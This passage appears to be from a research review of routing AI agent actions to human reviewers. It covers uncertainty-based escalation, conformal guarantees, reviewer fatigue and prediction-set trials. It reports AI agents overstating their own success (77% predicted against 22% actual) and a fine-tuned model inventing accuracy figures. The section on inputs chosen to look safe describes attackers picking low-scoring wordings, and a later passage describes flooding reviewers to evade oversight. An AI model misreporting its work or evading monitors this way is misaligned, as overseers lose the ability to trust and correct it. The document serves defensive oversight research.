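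On videos of workplace hazards, with a 5% limit on wrong final decisions, the system sent 21.7% of cases to a person, compared with 57.1% for a method that calibrated the AI's confidence without learning from the labels. Across four datasets, the system made 25% to 81% fewer human queries than other methods.

The guarantee holds at every time step, even while the model changes, but it assumes that cases come independently from one fixed distribution and that the reviewer is always right. In the experiments, the reviewer was the benchmark's answer key. The limit covers all wrong decisions, including false alarms, as a share of all cases. If 3% of cases were hazardous, a system that cleared everything would meet the 5% limit, so an overseer of rare harms would need to apply the method to the miss rate instead.

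### Inputs chosen to look safe

Random audits and weights can't restore exchangeability when someone chooses inputs because they get low scores. Suppose the router misses 5% of harmful commands, and an attacker can see the scores of 20 wordings before sending one. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, the attacker has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. Exchangeability fails because the attacker can send the lowest-scoring of the 20 wordings rather than a random harmful command.

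Rahman and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind with a 2% limit. In the first, the attacker picked the least detectable of several successful attacks. The single fixed threshold had a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.5%, while separate thresholds for each role still let no attacks through because they were already so strict. In the second, the attacker avoided repeating the harmful value word for word. The detector's score for ranking attacked fields above harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.39, where 0.5 is chance, and the fixed threshold's failure rate reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the role thresholds on these attacks reduced the failure rate to 0.04%, but 84% of harmless fields were then changed or blocked.

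Recalibration protects only against attacks that the overseer has already seen and labelled. A random audit's chance of catching an action doesn't depend on the score. If each action has a 10% chance of being audited, an attacker who needs to complete 20 harmful actions will escape every audit only 12% of the time. The audit may come too late to prevent the first harm, but it gives the overseer a label for a type of action that the scorer misses.

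## Results of routing by uncertainty and the limits of human reviewers

Routing by uncertainty performs well in tests that assume reviewers correct every mistake. In an early benchmark of this kind, Kivlichan and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty was a much better guide than its toxicity score to which online comments need a human check. Real reviewers get tired, disagree with one another and struggle with many of the same cases as the model, so the gains in practice are probably smaller.

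### A benchmark on toxic comments

Kivlichan and colleagues trained five versions of BERT on Wikipedia discussion comments, 9.6% of which were toxic. The versions were the plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, SNGP and an ensemble of SNGP models. The researchers tested each version on other Wikipedia comments and on a much larger collection from about 50 news sites, where 2.5% were toxic. Each version gave every comment a probability p of being toxic. The system sent between 0.1% and 20% of the comments to a moderator and used the model's decision for the rest.

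Under one strategy, moderators first reviewed the comments with the highest predicted probability of toxicity, p. Under the other, they started with the highest p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Suppose two comments have calibrated scores of 0.95 and 0.50. Ranking by toxicity puts the 0.95 comment first, although removing it automatically would be a mistake only 5% of the time. Ranking by uncertainty puts the 0.50 comment first because an automatic decision on it would be wrong half the time.

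Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. It determines how much the reviews improve the whole system:

accuracy with reviews = accuracy of the model + share reviewed × review efficiency.

If moderators check 10% of comments and the model would have been wrong about 40% of those, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points.

Ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The AUROC of the whole system, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, rose by about 0.01. This increase looks small partly because the models alone already scored 0.97 on the Wikipedia comments, where changing the ranking helped more than any change to the model. On the news comments, the models alone scored only about 0.78 with ordinary training, and a training method that gives more weight to difficult examples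 also brought a large improvement.

At higher review shares, ranking by toxicity became more efficient than ranking by uncertainty, and the switch came at a lower share for the news comments. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to the models flagging harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so that a long list of high-scoring comments contains many errors. If the scores were calibrated and the cut-off were 0.5, ranking by toxicity could not be more efficient on average. The chance of error on a comment with score p would be p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and ranking by p(1 − p) puts the comments in the same order. The switch therefore suggests that the scores were miscalibrated. Ranking by uncertainty still gave the better system AUROC at high review shares.

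The benchmark supports sending cases close to the cut-off to review, but only where the system can also block actions automatically. If the alternative to a review is to clear the action, an action with a risk of 0.95 should be reviewed before one with a risk of 0.50. For sites where only a moderator may remove a comment, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mixture of the rankings by risk and by uncertainty. The results are not evidence for using the width of an interval, because p(1 − p) depends only on the mean risk. Ranking by p(1 − p) had a consistent advantage across the models, including plain BERT, which gives no distribution over the risk.

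The formula for accuracy also assumes a perfect reviewer. If reviewers are wrong about a share e of the cases they see, the gain shrinks to

share reviewed × (review efficiency − e).

With e = 10%, the 4-point gain in the example falls to 3 points. If review efficiency were only 5%, the reviews would lower accuracy by half a point. Reviewers are also likely to make more mistakes on uncertain cases than on average ones. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people working without AI help did worst on the cases where the model's uncertainty was highest.

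A review therefore helps only when the AI is wrong and the person is right. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured how often that happens, on 1,886 items that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning over long texts and the detection of deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the items, and people were right where it was wrong on only another 8.9%, so perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. Combining the AI's judgements with people's reached 69.3%, partly because routing by confidence could not pick out the items where people would have helped.

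### Language models that escalate their own decisions

Some agents have no separate scorer and hand a decision to a person when their own confidence is low. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on this choice. If a wrong action costs R times as much as an escalation, an agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. In the cost model used here, R is 100/20 = 5, so an agent should escalate below 80%, which is equivalent to the risk threshold of 0.20.

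The models predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, the toxicity of comments and people's taste in films. Each prompt included a statement of how reliable a simple rule was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction and then chose between acting on it and escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the results and read off the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time:

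| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most decisions even at 100% accuracy. The prompts didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But GPT-5-mini acts on about half of its predictions when they are barely better than a coin flip, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, escalates about half of its predictions when they are 91% accurate. Replacing one model with the other would drastically change the number of reviews, even with the same routing rule.

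The models' confidence also matched their accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence from how often it escalated when the prompt gave no accuracy figure. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimated confidence (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%) only because large errors cancelled out. Its confidence was as much as 38 points below its accuracy on loan applications and as much as 27 points above it on toxic comments.

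Stating the costs helped most when the model also reasoned at length. With R = 4, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62.0% of the time at first, 63.9% when the prompt stated the costs, and 78.8% when the model could also reason first. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning together raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 64.7% to 87.1%.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its rate of correct choices to almost exactly 100%, even on the film task, which was not in the training data. But the model learned only to read the accuracy from the prompt and do the arithmetic. When the prompt left the accuracy out, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and with R = 4 it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. An overseer would therefore still need a calibrated risk score from another source.

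How well a model's own confidence can fill that role depends on the task. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?* covers 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three question-answering benchmarks and one software engineering benchmark. Low confidence was a useful sign of error on the questions but of little use on the software tasks. The study's author trusts this difference between tasks more than the exact figures, which may not carry over to other models.

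A language model's confidence can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones when it answers questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports how well it does so by subject. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the AUROC was 0.76 on applied subjects but 0.50 on social science, no better than chance. The model got 41 of the 250 social-science questions wrong. Sending its 25 least confident answers to a reviewer would therefore have caught about four errors, roughly as many as sending 25 answers chosen at random.

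Software tasks are closer to what AI agents do, and agents can be extremely overconfident on them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents predicted a 77% success rate after finishing their tasks, when the true rate was 22%. A calibration set could correct these predictions if they were all too high by the same amount. But if the agents were equally confident about their successes and failures, the router couldn't use the scores, even after correction, to choose which tasks to send to a person.

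### When more reviews catch fewer harms

An upper-bound rule responds to doubt by sending more cases to people, which assumes that the extra reviews don't make the others worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models what happens if they do. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ cases catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C cases. Each case after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum after 65 cases.

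The simulation applies this formula to the paper's 125 labelled agent actions, 83 of which either needed approval or should have been blocked. A dangerous action can get through because the guard clears it or because a tired reviewer approves it:

| Capacity C | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
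|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a perfect reviewer, the best policy on the same actions was to escalate almost everything, because the paper weights a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. With a reviewer who tires, escalating everything was clearly worse than escalating about two-thirds. That is still far more than the reviewer's capacity (80 reviews when C = 25), because an exhausted reviewer who catches one danger in five is better than no reviewer.

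The same formula puts a limit on cautious routing. Take the earlier example of 1,000 actions, about 100 of them harmful, and suppose that one reviewer handles them all with a capacity of 150. If harmful actions are spread evenly through the queue, the results are:

| Rule | Reviews | Harms caught by a tireless reviewer | Harms caught by a reviewer who tires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 134 | 38 | 38 |
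| Upper-bound, σ = 0.02 | 193 | 48 | 44 |
| Upper-bound, σ = 0.06 | 382 | 73 | 41 |

Some caution in routing helps even with this reviewer. But going from the second rule to the third adds 189 reviews, at a cost of 3,780 units, and lets about three more harms through. If the intervals are wide because the scorer is poor, better labels or a second reviewer protect the overseer more than sending every doubtful case to the same person.

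The loss depends on the order of the queue. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, the extra low-risk cases would come last and would not tire the reviewer before the important decisions. The third rule would then catch about 50 harms. Moderators can often sort a backlog of comments by risk, but an agent usually has to wait for approval before it can continue, so the reviewer sees its actions roughly in the order it proposes them.

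Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue by surrounding a harmful action with harmless ones until the reviewer stops reading carefully. In the simulation, a guard that escalated fewer routine actions could withstand more of this flooding, but only up to a limit.

As the paper says, these results describe an assumed reviewer. Nobody fitted the formula to real people. It assumes that reviewers don't recover after a break and, too generously, that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. The 125 actions are also deliberately hard. A turning point is plausible for any reviewer who gets worse with load, but these results don't justify using the 64% figure in a routing rule.

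The paper also describes the problem that reviewers may not agree on what counts as dangerous. In its test, a language model labeled the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. An overseer who calibrated a scorer on the cautious reviewer's labels would conclude that 64% of these actions were unsafe, compared with 30% using the pragmatic reviewer's labels. A 95% interval computed from either set alone would not reflect this disagreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did.

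### What people do with a set or an interval

When a case reaches a reviewer, the overseer has to decide whether to show the uncertainty too. A calibrated probability, combined with the losses, implies one best decision, but a prediction set does not. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes several strategies that people might follow when they see a prediction set. It concludes that the value of such sets for human decisions remains elusive, because a coverage guarantee has no clear connection to the decision-maker's goals. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the sets help.

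Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 450 people. Each identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in Reddit comments, or the type of thing that a name in a sentence referred to. One group had no help, a second saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-answer sets on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant.

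The conformal sets did not consistently save time, but people relied on them about as much as the stated coverage warranted. When that coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%, they chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, respectively. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up with different participants, Cresswell and colleagues tested a less efficient method with the same coverage target, which raised the average size of the emotion sets from 2.49 answers to 2.77. Accuracy was 56.9% with these larger sets, compared with 59.1% with the smaller ones. Set size therefore affects reviewers as well as routing, and a router that selects the cases with the largest sets gives people the sets that help them least.

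In two of the three tasks, people who saw the sets were still less accurate than the model's first choice. On the emotion task, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time. Adding a person to that system to improve accuracy would have been a mistake, at least with members of the public as reviewers.

The benefit also varies with the type of case. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that on easy images, prediction sets were no better than showing the top answer or a fixed number of answers, and sometimes worse. Prediction sets helped somewhat on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. This is mildly encouraging for unfamiliar agent actions, although a scorer can't always produce a small set for those.

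A second trial exposed a conflict between fair coverage and fair results. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, had 600 people classify photographs of people by occupation, written biographies by occupation, and voice recordings by emotion. They compared ordinary conformal sets with sets calibrated separately for each age group or gender, which is the usual way to give every group the same coverage. To measure unfairness, they calculated how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer in each group and divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means that all groups benefited equally:

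| Task | One calibration for everyone | Separate calibration for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voice recordings | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate calibration made the results less equal on every task. Where the model is less accurate, each set needs more answers to reach the target coverage, and longer sets are less helpful. For photographs of older people, participants appeared to do slightly worse with separately calibrated sets than with no help, although the difference was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead.

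This doesn't undermine separate calibration as a routing method, but the overseer shouldn't assume that the interval used to route a case will also help the reviewer decide it. For a class with few labels, a list of the ten earlier cases and their outcomes might be more useful to the reviewer than a range from 0.02 to 0.40, though this would also need testing.

The trials with prediction sets used tasks with a list of possible answers. There is less evidence about numerical scores and intervals, and most of it concerns trust. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) studied numerical advice and concluded that advisers may be more persuasive when they put a reasonable confidence interval around their estimate. This helps only if the estimate is worth following. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Cabitza and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved decision accuracy by 20% among 184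 people solving logic puzzles.

Doctors also seem to like seeing an AI's uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on scans. When they could see its uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Neither number measures whether they caught more mistakes. In AI oversight, faster and more trusting reviews could equally mean that reviewers are starting to approve cases without reading them.

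In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy in the experiment left confident cases to the AI and sent uncertain ones to people, who saw the AI's full prediction. This is evidence from real participants in favour of routing by confidence. However, the policy routed cases by how confident the prediction was, so the result doesn't show whether an interval around the prediction would improve the choice of cases.

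No published study appears to have compared point and interval routing with real people reviewing the actions of AI agents. The case for interval routing in this setting therefore rests on theory, simulated reviewers and experiments on other tasks. A direct test would assign actions at random to one of the two rules, give both the same number of reviews, and include actions already known to be harmful, so that the overseer could count the misses. Without equal review numbers, an upper-bound rule could miss fewer harmful actions simply because it sent more actions to review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%, the test would need about 200 harmful actions for each rule. If harmful actions were 1% of the total, each rule would need about 20,000 actions. The reviewers would also have to work shifts long enough for fatigue to show.
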